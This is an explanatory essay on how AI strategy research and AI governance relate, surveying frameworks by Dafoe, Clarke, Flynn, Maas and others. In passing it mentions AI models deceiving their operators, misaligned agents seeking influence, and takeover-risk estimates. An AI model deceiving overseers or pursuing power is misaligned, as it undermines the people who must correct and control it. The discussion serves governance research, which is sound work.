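# AI strategy and AI governance: how the two fields relate and how the longtermist AI governance landscape is divided

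## What AI strategy and AI governance mean

AI governance is the set of norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence, along with the work of improving them. AI strategy research is the study of which high-level goals would make good outcomes from advanced AI more likely. Both fields took shape in the 2010s, largely among researchers who worried about what much more capable AI could do to humanity's long-run future. Many people have worked in both, and they disagree about the boundary between them.

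To see the difference, suppose a government is considering a legal limit on the size of training runs, the enormous calculations on specialised chips that developers use to make large AI models. The strategic question is whether a limit would make good outcomes more likely. Muehlhauser asked this about regulation in general in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a statement of priorities for the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and left it open. Tighter rules in the United States and Europe might reduce catastrophic risks, or they might increase them by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards and a less cooperative approach.

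A government that has decided to limit how much computing companies can use still has nearly everything else to decide. The remaining questions are governance questions, such as which body sets the limit, under what law, and how inspectors find out how much computing a company has used. Even choosing the number is hard. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) lists rival definitions of a "frontier" model. One starts at 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) of training and another at 2 × 10^24, which is fifty times lower.

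Numerical thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from adversaries. Maas calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a measurable proxy for a harm and the proxy becomes a less accurate measure of that harm over time.

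The two sets of questions affect each other. If nobody can verify how much computing a developer uses, a cap may only lead developers to train in secret, which would change the answer to the strategic question of whether a cap is wise.

### What counts as governance

Muehlhauser defined AI governance broadly, as the laws, policies, norms, political processes and institutions, whether local or global and inside or outside government, that influence how AI's development and deployment affect society. The definition so includes a company's internal rule about when to release a model and a habit among researchers of holding back dangerous results. Muehlhauser also distinguished governance research, which aims to work out what good governance would be, from practice and influence, which aims to get companies and governments to adopt it. Open Philanthropy funded both kinds of work.

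*AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford, distinguishes governance from AI safety. Safety work deals with the technical questions of how people build AI, while governance deals with the institutions and contexts in which they build and use it. For example, finding a training method that stops a model from deceiving its operators is safety work, while making sure that a laboratory has the time, the incentive and perhaps the legal duty to use that method before release is governance. Dafoe thought poor governance could easily undo safety work, because safety measures plausibly take time and money, and developers in a race have reason to skimp on both.

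Some writers use "AI governance" to mean rules and institutions, others the study of them, and others the effort to change them. Maas's list has examples of each. The claim that strategy is part of governance therefore sounds natural if governance means a field of study, but odd if it means laws.

### What counts as strategy

Outside this literature, "AI strategy" usually means a company's or government's plan for AI. Prefactor's *AI Strategy*, a glossary entry from a software vendor, defines it as an organisation's plan for adopting, scaling and governing AI to meet its business objectives. A national AI strategy is a government's plan for its own country's research, industry and use of AI. Even specialists use the term in more than one sense. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, once described its research on "China's AI strategy" and its advice to governments and industry leaders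 "on AI strategy" in neighbouring paragraphs. A company or ministry writing an AI plan mostly knows its goals already, whereas AI strategy research is about which goals to pursue on behalf of everyone whom advanced AI will affect.

An early statement of that sense comes from Brundage's *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Brundage defined AI policy as "the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI", and AI strategy as the study of the big-picture questions within AI policy, such as whether AI should be narrowly or widely distributed and which research problems deserve priority.

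Brundage mostly classed such questions as "long-term AI policy", meaning issues that arise only once AI is far more advanced, or become much more acute then. Short-term policy covered issues such as algorithmic bias and liability for driverless cars. He estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt specifically with highly capable future systems. He also warned in the guide that the "long-term" issues might arise sooner than many people expected.

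### The longtermist vocabulary

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history of the Oxford institute where much of this thinking developed, traces part of longtermism's impetus to a 2003 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on "astronomical waste". Bostrom argued, roughly, that a future civilisation could use the resources of a vast stretch of the universe to create value. If value adds up, each delay in getting there wastes a tiny fraction of it, while extinction would forfeit all of it, so reducing the risk of extinction matters more than hurrying. Someone who denies that value adds up in this way, or that future people count as much as present ones, need not accept this conclusion.

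A person who counts only people alive today has to take seriously the patients who might die while the training ceiling delays an AI-designed cure. A longtermist may accept a long delay if it slightly reduces the chance of permanent disaster. Longtermist AI governance is governance work that people do for this sort of reason, so the label describes a motive rather than a distinct set of activities. Muehlhauser, for example, was willing to fund work that seemed likely to help whether or not the people doing it shared the concern.

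An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Humanity could permanently lose its potential even if everybody survived. Dafoe's list of catastrophic risks includes a totalitarian regime that holds on to power with advanced lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons, which would count as an existential risk if nobody could ever overthrow it. The definition excludes a pandemic that kills millions but from which societies recover.

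Transformative AI, a term that Open Philanthropy introduced in 2016, is AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, or larger. The definition doesn't specify what the AI must be able to do. Muehlhauser's extreme example is a set of quite narrow systems that automate parts of nuclear command in the United States and Russia and cause an unintended nuclear war. Maas lists other definitions that are more quantitative, such as software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster. He pointed out that all of these definitions have a practical weakness, because people may be able to tell that AI was transformative only after it has spread through the economy, when it is late for regulators to act. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, wrote in his introduction to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the transformation had begun and that the open question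 was how decision-makers could shape it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI passes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. People dispute how long it would last. "Intelligence explosion" is an old name for a fast takeoff in which each generation of machines builds a smarter one. The length matters greatly for a training ceiling because a legislature could revise its threshold many times over twenty years, as American officials did with computer exports, but might get only one attempt in six months.

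A threat model describes the steps by which AI could lead to a particular serious harm. Luca Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, published one in December 2025 about lone attackers who use AI to start an epidemic. Righetti assumed that AI increases by ten percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also helps them plan an attack. He combined historical cases, expert estimates and base rates, and concluded that the yearly probability of such an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. This increase would add 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

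Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed the work and reached similar central estimates, but all with high uncertainty, so the figures are better read as a structured guess than as a measurement. The structure is still useful because it shows that a ceiling on training would help if only very large runs produce the dangerous ability, but not if smaller models develop it too.

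Intermediate goals are more specific than "reduce existential risk", which is too general to act on, but broader than a single intervention such as one clause in one bill. Examples include tighter regulation of AI in the United States and better methods for gaining high assurance that an advanced system will behave as intended. Open Philanthropy had come to support the second of these. For many intermediate goals, according to Muehlhauser, nobody knew whether reaching them would do good or harm, a problem the essay calls "sign uncertainty".

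Muehlhauser gives the example of a $1 million grant with a 60% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 40% chance of creating 100 units of benefit. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000. To extend the example, suppose the grant has only a 30% chance of doing roughly nothing and a 30% chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected value drops to 40 − 30 = 10 units, and each unit costs $100,000, even though the size and chance of the benefit are the same. Muehlhauser wrote that this kind of doubt was often enough to take a goal off the priority list, which is a large part of why the funder paid for research into goals.

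### Where the terms came from

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, initially for three years. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central to its work later, partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

The institute's members came to call their broader subject "macrostrategy", the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. According to Sandberg, much of this work was a search for "crucial considerations", facts that would overturn a whole plan, such as discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. AI strategy research searches for the same kind of facts about AI.

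AI governance had a more practical origin. FHI's researchers came to think that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because laboratories and states would still have to adopt it. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman had modelled a winner-takes-all race between AI projects and found that it could push developers to rush. FHI's Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre started in 2016, and Allan Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program.

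In those years, "policy" and "strategy" were used together. *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists* (Wiblin, 6 June 2017) announced Brundage's recently launched guide to careers in "AI policy and strategy". Carrick Flynn used the same pair in the title of an essay that September. According to the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, Flynn also coined that term, for research in areas where the core concepts, questions and methods are still poorly defined, as they were in AI policy and strategy at the time.

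The names were still not settled a year later. Dafoe told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that the community had historically called the subject "AI strategy", but that "AI governance" or "AI politics" would also work. But in the same conversation, Dafoe used "AI governance" for only one of the subject's three parts, which asks what institutions people should build if they manage to cooperate. By August 2018, the published agenda was titled *AI Governance*, and that part had been renamed "AI ideal governance".

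Accounts also differ on whether GovAI was founded in 2016, 2017 or 2018. According to GovAI's own history, a research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016, the Oxford programme followed in 2017, and Dafoe founded the Centre in 2018 as the successor to both. The interview with Dafoe, published on 18 May 2018, describes the Centre as already operating with almost a dozen people, so it was founded in the first months of that year. When GovAI wrote at the start of 2026 that it was "founded ten years ago", it was evidently counting from the start of the Yale group.

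### Above, inside or beside

One definition that Maas collected describes AI strategy research as the study of how people can best steer through the arrival of advanced AI, including its political, economic, military, governance and ethical dimensions. Dafoe defines the field of AI governance in almost the same words, with the same five dimensions. These definitions barely distinguish the two fields, but the training ceiling raises two different kinds of question, and people disagree about how work on one should relate to work on the other.

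Some people place strategy above governance, with research identifying the goals and then plans, policies and advocacy carrying them out. Others treat strategy as part of governance. Dafoe's agenda makes the study of AI's likely course one part of governance research, and so does Maas's companion review, *Advanced AI governance* (2023), whose first line of work maps "strategic parameters", features of the world such as the pace of AI progress that determine which measures make sense. One can also see the two as parallel, with people building the expertise and institutions for good decisions while the choice of goals stays open.

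The disagreement affects how people should work on the ceiling. If strategy comes first, drafting should wait for reasonable evidence that a ceiling would help. If strategy is part of governance, the people drafting the law should investigate that question themselves. If the two run in parallel, a government could start measuring computing power and training inspectors now, which it might need to do even if it never sets a limit.

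## The view that strategy sets the goals and governance carries them out

People who want strategy to come first mostly start from sign uncertainty, the doubt about whether a goal would do good or harm. Suppose a training ceiling is equally likely to create 100 units of benefit or 100 units of harm. Its expected value is zero, and hiring better lawyers and lobbyists doesn't change that, because they make both outcomes more likely by the same amount. If researchers could find out in advance which outcome to expect, and governments adopted the ceiling only if it would help, the expected value would rise to 0.5 × 100 = 50 units. Research that gives the right answer only 60% of the time still helps, but the expected value falls to (0.5 × 0.6 × 100) − (0.5 × 0.4 × 100) = 10 units.

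### Flynn's case for waiting

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn argued that AI policy was in roughly this position. Flynn, who recruited staff for FHI and managed its AI strategy programme, saw many more talented people who wanted to help than the field could use. He attributed this mostly to unresolved questions that were tangled up with one another. Researchers didn't know whether a world with one leading AI project would be safer than a world with many, how open their work should be, or how states could avoid an arms race. Until someone separated these questions, other researchers had nothing definite to study. Disentanglement research was meant to do this, and Flynn thought that even a little progress on it could create work for dozens or hundreds of people.

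Ben Garfinkel gave an example that is clearer than Flynn's definition. Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler had all written about how advanced AI might arrive. They disagreed, but they also struggled to explain their exact views to one another because terms such as "recursive self-improvement" were too vague. Garfinkel thought that a good taxonomy of scenarios would let people say that a policy would help in scenarios A and B but not in C. They could then argue about which scenario was likely, a much more ordinary research question.

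Flynn concluded that most policy work should wait, writing that "the framers need the foundation finished before they can start". Nobody could yet say whether governments should tighten or loosen intellectual property law for machine learning, set up national AI laboratories, or make developers strictly liable for accidents. A wrong choice would also be hard to undo, since lobbyists who have just won a law can't easily ask for the opposite. Flynn also saw reason not to trust instincts from other areas of policy. He had heard thoughtful people make at least minimally plausible arguments that antitrust law and open research might be harmful and that invasive surveillance might be useful, though they were exploring these ideas rather than defending them.

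He did allow a few exceptions, saying that governments could already fund safety research, commit to a principle of the common good, and avoid arms races. More tentatively, he suggested joint research projects between governments, based in neutral countries. Brundage, who had read a draft, doubted that such detailed proposals could be robust yet. He thought big new projects might leak information or politicise the subject, and that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that agreed to inspections. The exchange is decent evidence for Flynn's general point, because both thought arms races were bad but they couldn't agree on a remedy.

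The argument's main weakness is that Flynn couldn't explain how to do disentanglement research. He had tried it and failed, and the only sign of talent he knew of was a record of having done it well. That makes it hard to estimate how long everyone else would have to wait. Some readers of the draft also thought the field already had plenty of concrete questions to work on. The essay is now labelled "No longer endorsed", with no explanation, so it is unclear which parts Flynn no longer accepts. It is still the plainest statement of why policy might have to wait for strategy.

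### When strategy research pays

Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, writing in 2019 for the research group Convergence, made a similar argument about existential risk as a whole. They also tried to work out when strategy research should stop being the priority.

One framework divides research into three levels and two supporting kinds. Values research, which is roughly ethics, is about what people should want. Strategy research is about how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as reducing existential risk. Tactics research is about how to carry out part of the resulting plan. If the plan includes reducing competition over human-level AI, for example, a tactics researcher might study how the American and Chinese governments could come to trust each other on AI. Informing research covers what the world is like, and improvement research develops better concepts and methods for the other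 four kinds.

The levels matter because work at each one depends on the level before it. Someone who hears about a better method of writing genes but has no strategy for reducing biological risk can't tell how to act on that information. According to Rozendal and colleagues, people who skip strategy research end up relying on a strategy they have never examined. One such strategy is to try to persuade influential people of whatever seems important, which can backfire.

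They answer the question of timing with a model in which the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because the level above may still be unsettled, so researchers waste effort on questions that turn out not to matter, and because the concepts are still confused, which disentanglement aims to fix. The curve then steepens because each good piece of work suggests several more. It flattens once researchers have either answered the big questions or found them intractable. By then, research one level down is usually more valuable.

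Rozendal and colleagues gave no equation, but the logistic function, the standard S-curve, illustrates their reasoning. Let V be the value a line of research has produced so far, and L the most it could ever produce. The value of the next bit of work is proportional to V × (1 − V/L), which is close to zero when V is near 0 or L and greatest when V is half of L. So strategy research adds the most value midway through, not when people are most confused. Very early work is valuable mainly because it moves the field up to the steep part of the curve, which fits Flynn's report that progress was painfully slow yet extremely valuable.

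However, the model predicts slow progress at both ends of the curve, so a field that seems stuck may need a few more years of conceptual work, or it may have learned about as much as it is going to. These two possibilities call for opposite decisions. Rozendal and colleagues judged that existential risk research was still young because researchers disagreed about basic matters, such as how the risk divides among different causes and when an AI takeoff might happen. This disagreement is reasonable evidence of ignorance, but it doesn't show that more research would have removed that ignorance.

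They also wrote that people with strategic clarity would know who the relevant actors are, what those actors can do, how the future might unfold as a result, which sequences of actions are good, and how to rank them. Such people would also know that they had missed no important consideration. Nobody can check that last condition, so a researcher who takes it literally can always justify another year of study. Rozendal and colleagues saw a related danger, that research exaggerating the uncertainty could hold back careful people while less careful ones take the lead.

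Their recommendation was therefore about where to put additional effort, and they didn't want everyone to do strategy research. They thought some people should still work on tactics and even implementation, partly because trying things out is informative. A shortage of time could also be a reason not to put strategy first. If human-level AI is close, acting on today's best guess may be better than building a strategy from the top down, and if a government is about to do something hard to reverse, stepping in to limit the damage may make sense. The three were unsure how much time there was and were reluctant to act as though it was short.

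### Clarke's spectrum

Jade Leung noticed that a draft of Flynn's essay went straight from strategy research to implementation, leaving out research into which policies could put a strategy into effect. Sam Clarke's map of longtermist AI governance, published in January 2022, fills that gap. Clarke arranged the field's work on a spectrum from foundational to applied, and guessed that about 60 people were doing it.

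Strategy research, the search for high-level goals, is at the foundational end. One of Clarke's examples is forecasting when transformative AI will arrive. If it will arrive soon, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising, and if it is very far away, longtermists should probably work on something else. Another is research on where the danger comes from. If most of it comes from advanced AI agents with goals their developers didn't intend, governance should concentrate on whoever will build such agents first.

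This work directly helps people choose between the many possible goals. Clarke also expected indirect benefits. A clear account of the field's goals would attract more people to it, and would help anyone trying to persuade a government to do something costly, since they need to explain why.

Clarke drew two distinctions within strategy research that people often confuse. Targeted research answers one question to help answer another, known question. For example, a researcher might estimate how much computation the human brain performs in order to forecast when machines could match it. The use of exploratory research is less certain. Someone might study China's industrial policy expecting it to bear on several strategic questions, without knowing which ones.

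The other distinction is between broad and narrow questions. "How much existential risk does advanced AI pose?" is broad, while "How much of it comes from AI agents that seek influence?" is narrower. Similarly, asking how deep learning models improve as they get bigger is broader than asking the same about large language models alone. Strategy research can include narrow questions, because the answer to one can determine a very large decision, as the brain example shows. Clarke thought narrow questions were often the better choice, especially for junior researchers, because people are more likely to be able to answer them.

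Tactics research looks for plans that would achieve a goal. Clarke's examples include work on making AI developers' claims about their systems verifiable, so that outsiders can hold companies to them, and work on antitrust law, which can hinder companies that want to cooperate on AI development. Such research has an impact most obviously when someone uses the plan. Dafoe called this the "product model" of research and contrasted it with a "field-building model", in which researchers gain expertise, connections and credibility even if no one uses the plan. Because of these benefits, Clarke thought tactics research could be worth doing before anyone had settled on a goal.

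Policy development turns a plan into a precise request, in language that suits the institution receiving it. One example is a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development. Advocacy means trying to get the request accepted, which includes deciding who should make it, to whom and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, did this when it called for a commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Civil servants or company staff then implement the policy. For example, a laboratory would be implementing a corporate policy if it changed its publication rules to follow the Partnership on AI's recommendations on releasing research responsibly.

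This applied work helps directly if it produces good policies, and the details matter a great deal because one loophole can make a regulation useless. It also gives people practice. Clarke didn't want the field to wait until crunch time, when the most important decisions about transformative AI are made, to learn how governments work. But he worried that a bad policy could restrict what later governments can do. Given the uncertainty, he mostly favoured measures that build a general capacity to respond, such as monitoring, along with a few specific ones that were obviously good.

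Field-building is outside the spectrum because it supplies people for every stage. It recruits people through fellowships and introductory courses, and it makes existing researchers more effective, for example by writing research agendas or making it easier to hire assistants. Clarke described two ways this could be useful. In a "growth model", the field becomes a large body of people who share its aims and have the right skills. In a "metropolis model", which he took from Dafoe, the field builds dense connections to policymakers, social scientists and machine learning researchers and draws on what they know.

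AI Safety Fundamentals, a team that publishes courses and career advice, later described the whole sequence as one that "starts with confusion and (ideally) ends with good decisions". Clarke called the whole sequence, including strategy research, longtermist AI governance, so strategy is the first stage of governance on his map. Rozendal and colleagues had earlier made a similar suggestion in a footnote, saying with some uncertainty that "AI governance" might mean AI strategy and AI policy together.

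### One idea from start to finish

The Windfall Clause, another of Clarke's examples of tactics research, is useful for following an idea through all the stages. Under the clause, an AI company commits in advance to give away a large share of its profits if they become enormous.

Researchers start with a strategic question about how fast AI will progress. They might conclude that it will improve in a sudden jump. In that case, only a few developers are likely to be able to build the decisive systems, and most of the value of governance will come from influencing those developers. A sensible goal would then be to weaken their incentive to race.

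Tactics researchers look for a tool that would do this, such as a clause requiring the winner of a race to give away part of the prize. In an invented case, the prize is 100 units. A company that skimps on safety raises its chance of winning by 10 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, and expects to lose 7 units through accidents, so it skimps. If the winner has to give away half of the prize, the better chance of winning is worth only 5 units, and skimping no longer pays. The clause would not deter a founder who wants power or glory, so the choice of tool depends on understanding what motivates the people involved.

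Next, somebody has to draft the clause, which must define the profits that trigger the payment, name the recipients, and remain binding if the company is sold or shareholders sue. Advocates then choose whom to approach, perhaps a sympathetic board member. They have good reason to do so early, while the profits are hypothetical and the promise costs little. Finally, the board adopts the clause, accountants apply it, and ideally someone outside the company checks their figures.

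The strategy-first view is right that the strategic premise affects every later step. If progress turns out to be gradual and twenty companies are close behind the leaders, a promise signed by only three companies leaves the rest free to race. A tax on all of them might be better. In that case, the advocates should have been talking to legislators instead of company boards, and the lawyers would have wasted their time, however well they drafted the promise.

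The example is illustrative rather than historical. In 2022, a reader of Clarke's map doubted that any idea in AI governance had yet gone through the full sequence, and wondered whether climate policy or nuclear risk might offer a case to study. AI Safety Fundamentals listed some successes of strategy research from about that time. It credited the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington, with arguably establishing that the supply chain for AI chips has "chokepoints" where governments could intervene, and research on takeoff with getting many people to take gradual progress seriously. These successes changed what researchers believed, as the view predicts for its first stage, but they don't show that the later stages follow.

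### Strategy above technical work too

Some people extend the view beyond policy. Peter Slattery divided the AI safety community into strategy, governance, technical and movement-building groups while trying to work out what movement-building should aim for. He compared the strategy group to the executive branch and the others to government departments, with governance as something like the State Department.

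His questions about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, show the intended division of labour. Strategists ask how funders should distribute money for interpretability research. Technical researchers ask how to make models easier to interpret, governance people ask which interpretability policy suits a particular setting, and movement-builders ask what the researchers need. On this view, strategists can affect the number of engineers as well as the content of laws.

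A reader asked Slattery whether governance organisations should defer to strategy organisations. He thought "deferring" was too strong, but suspected that many governance organisations would welcome strategic advice. Another reader saw no benefit in the separation, since people in governance already thought about overall strategy. Slattery replied that he was describing how the community worked, not how it should work, and that much strategy research, such as forecasting based on comparisons with the brain, didn't belong to governance. His executive branch therefore can't give orders, and has influence only if the other groups find its conclusions convincing.

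Nicolas Moës and Caroline Jeanmaire produced a much more detailed map, with 17 activities, based mainly on experience with institutions in Europe and the United States. The training ceiling can serve as an example of how a measure moves along their main pathway, which runs through law. Strategy researchers suggest considering a limit on computing power. Applied researchers study how a limit might work, think tanks write recommendations, and lobbyists take them to legislators, who weigh them against many other pressures. If a law passes, regulators issue guidance and a standards body may specify how to measure the computing power used. Inside a company, compliance staff interpret the rules, managers change how engineers work, and the engineers keep records for inspectors to check. Some years later, evaluators may study whether the law worked, and their findings can inform new recommendations.

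Strategy is at the start of this pathway, but Moës and Jeanmaire attribute only modest influence to it. In their account of industry self-regulation, companies usually form coalitions in response to bad press or attention from regulators. Applied research only occasionally informs them, and strategy research only occasionally informs the applied research. When a single company changes its own rules, the process begins with employees, investors or others who want something different, and there is no research stage. The strategy-first view therefore describes only some of how AI governance happens, though its supporters can reply that they are describing how the work should be done.

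*The x-risk policy pipeline & interventions for improving it*, a diagram that researcher Michael Aird gave himself 30 minutes to draw, shows a similar sequence from research to implementation. Moës found it reassuring that its steps matched his own map almost exactly. The match is only weak support, because both maps came from the same small community and may share its assumptions. Aird also warned that the diagram made the process look simpler and more one-way than it is.

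### What strategists learn from policy work

AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and a reader with experience of medicine, replying to Flynn, doubted that clever outsiders could understand such complex organisations by theorising. The reader argued that ten smart people asked for a tidy set of hypotheses about the medical establishment would "hallucinate some nonsense", which someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The reader suggested that working inside the relevant institutions, or at least with them, on less important problems might be better preparation for AI strategy.

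This objection applies more to some strategic questions than to others. Working in a ministry won't teach someone whether AI progress will be sudden. But insiders are likely to know whether the ministry could inspect a data centre, or whether a company's board would keep an expensive promise, and theorists tend to get such questions wrong. Flynn partly agreed, since his list of people the field needed included those with high-level experience of policy, diplomacy and defence. Muehlhauser goes further and advises most people who want to do strategy research to work first in a key government or a leading AI company. If that is good advice, strategy can still come logically before governance in a decision, but the people doing it will often have spent years in governance first.

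Clarke conceded that work later in his spectrum sometimes informs work earlier in it. Advocates learn what officials will accept, and policy developers revise their proposals to suit. In the Windfall Clause example, a lawyer might discover that no court would enforce the promise. Tactics researchers would then need another tool, and if every tool for restraining the leading developers failed in the same way, strategists would have to reconsider the goal. AI Safety Fundamentals accounts for this by including studies of a proposal's technical, legal and political feasibility in strategy research, even though such studies can look just like tactics research.

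Rozendal and colleagues accepted that dealing with policymakers is informative but thought it risky while the strategy was unclear, because a clumsy approach could make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. They preferred early policy work to focus on near-term and medium-term issues, where mistakes would do less lasting harm. In 2017, klevanoff, another reader of Flynn's essay, argued that waiting also has risks. Officials in Washington and Beijing were already paying attention to AI, so if the strategists made no recommendations, people who had thought less carefully would make them and gain the influence. Strategists could also learn from small, reversible mistakes made early, with less harm than from large ones made late. But klevanoff admitted that people may not know beforehand which mistakes are reversible.

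By 2026 some people in the field thought the wait should be over. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, published that July by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, argues nearly the opposite of Flynn's essay. It argues that companies and governments are failing to apply measures that researchers already agree on, and that American AI safety work has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Dickens, in *AI safety landscape and strategic gap*, reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations and also found that advocacy for implementing policies was neglected. In the terms of the 2019 model, both imply that research has reached the flatter part of its curve.

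The evidence for this is mixed. The CeSIA essay cites ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 35%, while a company that combined every good practice in the industry would have scored 59%. Anthropic could therefore have gained 24 points by copying other companies. The remaining 41 points would have required practices that no company had adopted, and the ratings don't show whether companies lacked the research or the will to adopt them. The ratings date from 2024, and companies may have improved since.

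The essay's stronger argument is that independent testing, incident reports and similar measures reduce risk and also produce the data that would show whether existing methods are enough. Companies are unlikely to volunteer data that could justify restricting them. If so, some strategic questions will stay open until governments act, however long researchers think about them. The essay's author acknowledges that he has an interest in this conclusion, because his think tank does this kind of advocacy.

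He also relies on strategy research to make the case. To show what political will could achieve, he cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% if developers make roughly today's level of effort. Greenblatt put the risk at about 7% with a strong international agreement and a slowdown, and later raised that figure to about 19%. These are one researcher's guesses, but they bear on which high-level goal is worth pursuing, and advocates need some judgement about that to know what to ask for. The essay recommends several kinds of further research, including work that could show its own strategy to be harmful, for instance by establishing that a takeover by humans using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI.

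## The view that strategy is one part of governance

If advocates need an estimate of takeover risk to decide what to ask for, they have good reason to count making that estimate as part of their own field. Dafoe took this view in a footnote to his August 2018 agenda, where he wrote that AI safety and AI governance could serve as exclusive and exhaustive categories for the work that beneficial AI requires. This division leaves no separate field for strategy, so someone who forecasts AI progress or studies how AI might cause a disaster, without doing technical safety work, is doing governance research.

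Dafoe defined governance broadly because he saw the main dangers from advanced AI as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. He thought building the right institutions was "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with them. People can't design such institutions without knowing what AI will be able to do, roughly when, and who will control it. *A summary of current work in AI governance*, an overview on the EA Forum, also treats threat models as part of the field.

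### Three clusters of questions

Dafoe divided the field into the technical landscape, AI politics and AI ideal governance, and compared them to parts of building a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like examining the city's inputs, such as the price and strength of steel. Studying AI politics is like working out what developers, residents and businesses want, and how their conflicts could leave all of them worse off. Work on ideal governance is like drawing up a master plan that everyone might accept.

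The agenda concentrates on extreme risks, and Dafoe named four sources of catastrophe. The first is a totalitarian regime that AI makes too strong to overthrow. The second is a war between great powers, either because AI gives a huge advantage to whoever strikes first or because automated systems escalate a crisis faster than people can manage it. The third is broadly superhuman systems whose goals don't fully match human values, which developers are more likely to build if they are racing each other. The fourth is value erosion. If each country can gain an edge by giving up a little privacy or equality, all of them may keep doing so until they have lost much of what they wanted to protect.

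Each risk raises questions in every cluster. For war, technical researchers ask whether AI could let one country destroy another's nuclear weapons before the other can retaliate. Political researchers ask what a government would do if it feared this, and others design an agreement that might reassure it. Dafoe expected most work to draw on more than one cluster, which makes it hard to separate the people who study the problem from those who design the response.

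### The technical landscape

Dafoe first asked whether many powerful abilities will arrive at about the same time. If so, research on which comes first would be mostly wasted, and much of the rest of his list would change.

He used a simple function to show how progress could be sudden. Suppose progress depends on whichever of three inputs is scarcest, so that f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z). If X is 0 and the other two are 1, progress is 0, and raising X to 1 raises progress to 1. X might be a training dataset, with computing power and algorithms already in place. Someone who tracked only what AI systems can do would get no warning of the jump, but someone who measured the inputs could see that only one was missing.

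Sceptics replied that technology usually advances gradually and unevenly. If so, some transformative abilities will arrive long before others, and it matters what the early ones are like. Dafoe asked, for example, whether they would favour defence, meaning that an attacker has to use more resources than a defender. He thought that technology favouring defence generally makes a world with several powers more stable.

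The second part of the cluster is about measuring and forecasting progress. In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found that the computing used in leading training runs was doubling every 3.5 months, or about elevenfold growth a year. The research group AI Impacts found that the computing a dollar could buy was doubling only every three to five years, or growing 15–26% a year. Together the figures imply that spending on the largest runs was growing roughly ninefold a year, though specialised AI chips may have improved faster than computing in general. At that rate only the richest companies and states would soon be able to afford the leading runs. This would make a training ceiling easier to enforce, because inspectors would have few places to visit.

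Dafoe also set out what makes a good early indicator of an important event. If E is the event and Y the indicator, P(Y | E) and P(not Y | not E) should both be close to 1, and very close if E is unlikely. If E has a 10% chance of happening and both probabilities are 0.95, the chance of a true alarm is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 and the chance of a false one is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. About a third of alarms would then be false, which matters for a government ready to halt AI development at the first alarm.

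The cluster's third part is AI safety. Dafoe wanted governance researchers, rather than doing the engineering, to find out how much developers have to put into safety, whether they have to do so early or late, and whether outsiders can tell that a system is safe. For example, if most of the work has to wait until a dangerous system exists, a developer needs a long enough lead over its competitors to stop and do it.

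### AI politics

This cluster starts with domestic politics because AI could change who holds power within a country. Dictators have needed soldiers to obey orders, and officers have sometimes checked them by refusing. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. But AI could also help citizens act together. Dafoe imagined software that tracks promises by American voters to back a third-party candidate if 40% of the electorate does the same.

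Public opinion gets its own set of questions because expert opinion alone can be a poor guide to what policy a government will adopt, as it was with Sputnik. American intelligence knew about Soviet progress before the satellite's launch in 1957, and the Eisenhower administration tried to persuade the public that the launch wasn't a significant development. The public disagreed, and within months the government had reoriented its technology policy and created the research agency now called DARPA.

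The next set of questions, on international political economy, is about wealth. A company with more users gets more data, which improves its product and attracts more users. Dafoe thought this could leave a few firms with most of the world's income from AI. Countries without such firms might subsidise national champions, or cut taxes to attract foreign ones. He expected these questions to become less important once AI offered a strategic military advantage, because security would then dominate economic policy.

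International security includes the question of how states might avoid or end a race. Many people in the field believed that a race is most dangerous when the leader is only slightly ahead. If so, it may be safer for the leader to keep its research secret. Dafoe called the claim about close races plausible and important but asked whether it was robust, citing an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. The disagreement is about how rivals behave, and resolving it could lead a laboratory to reverse its publication policy.

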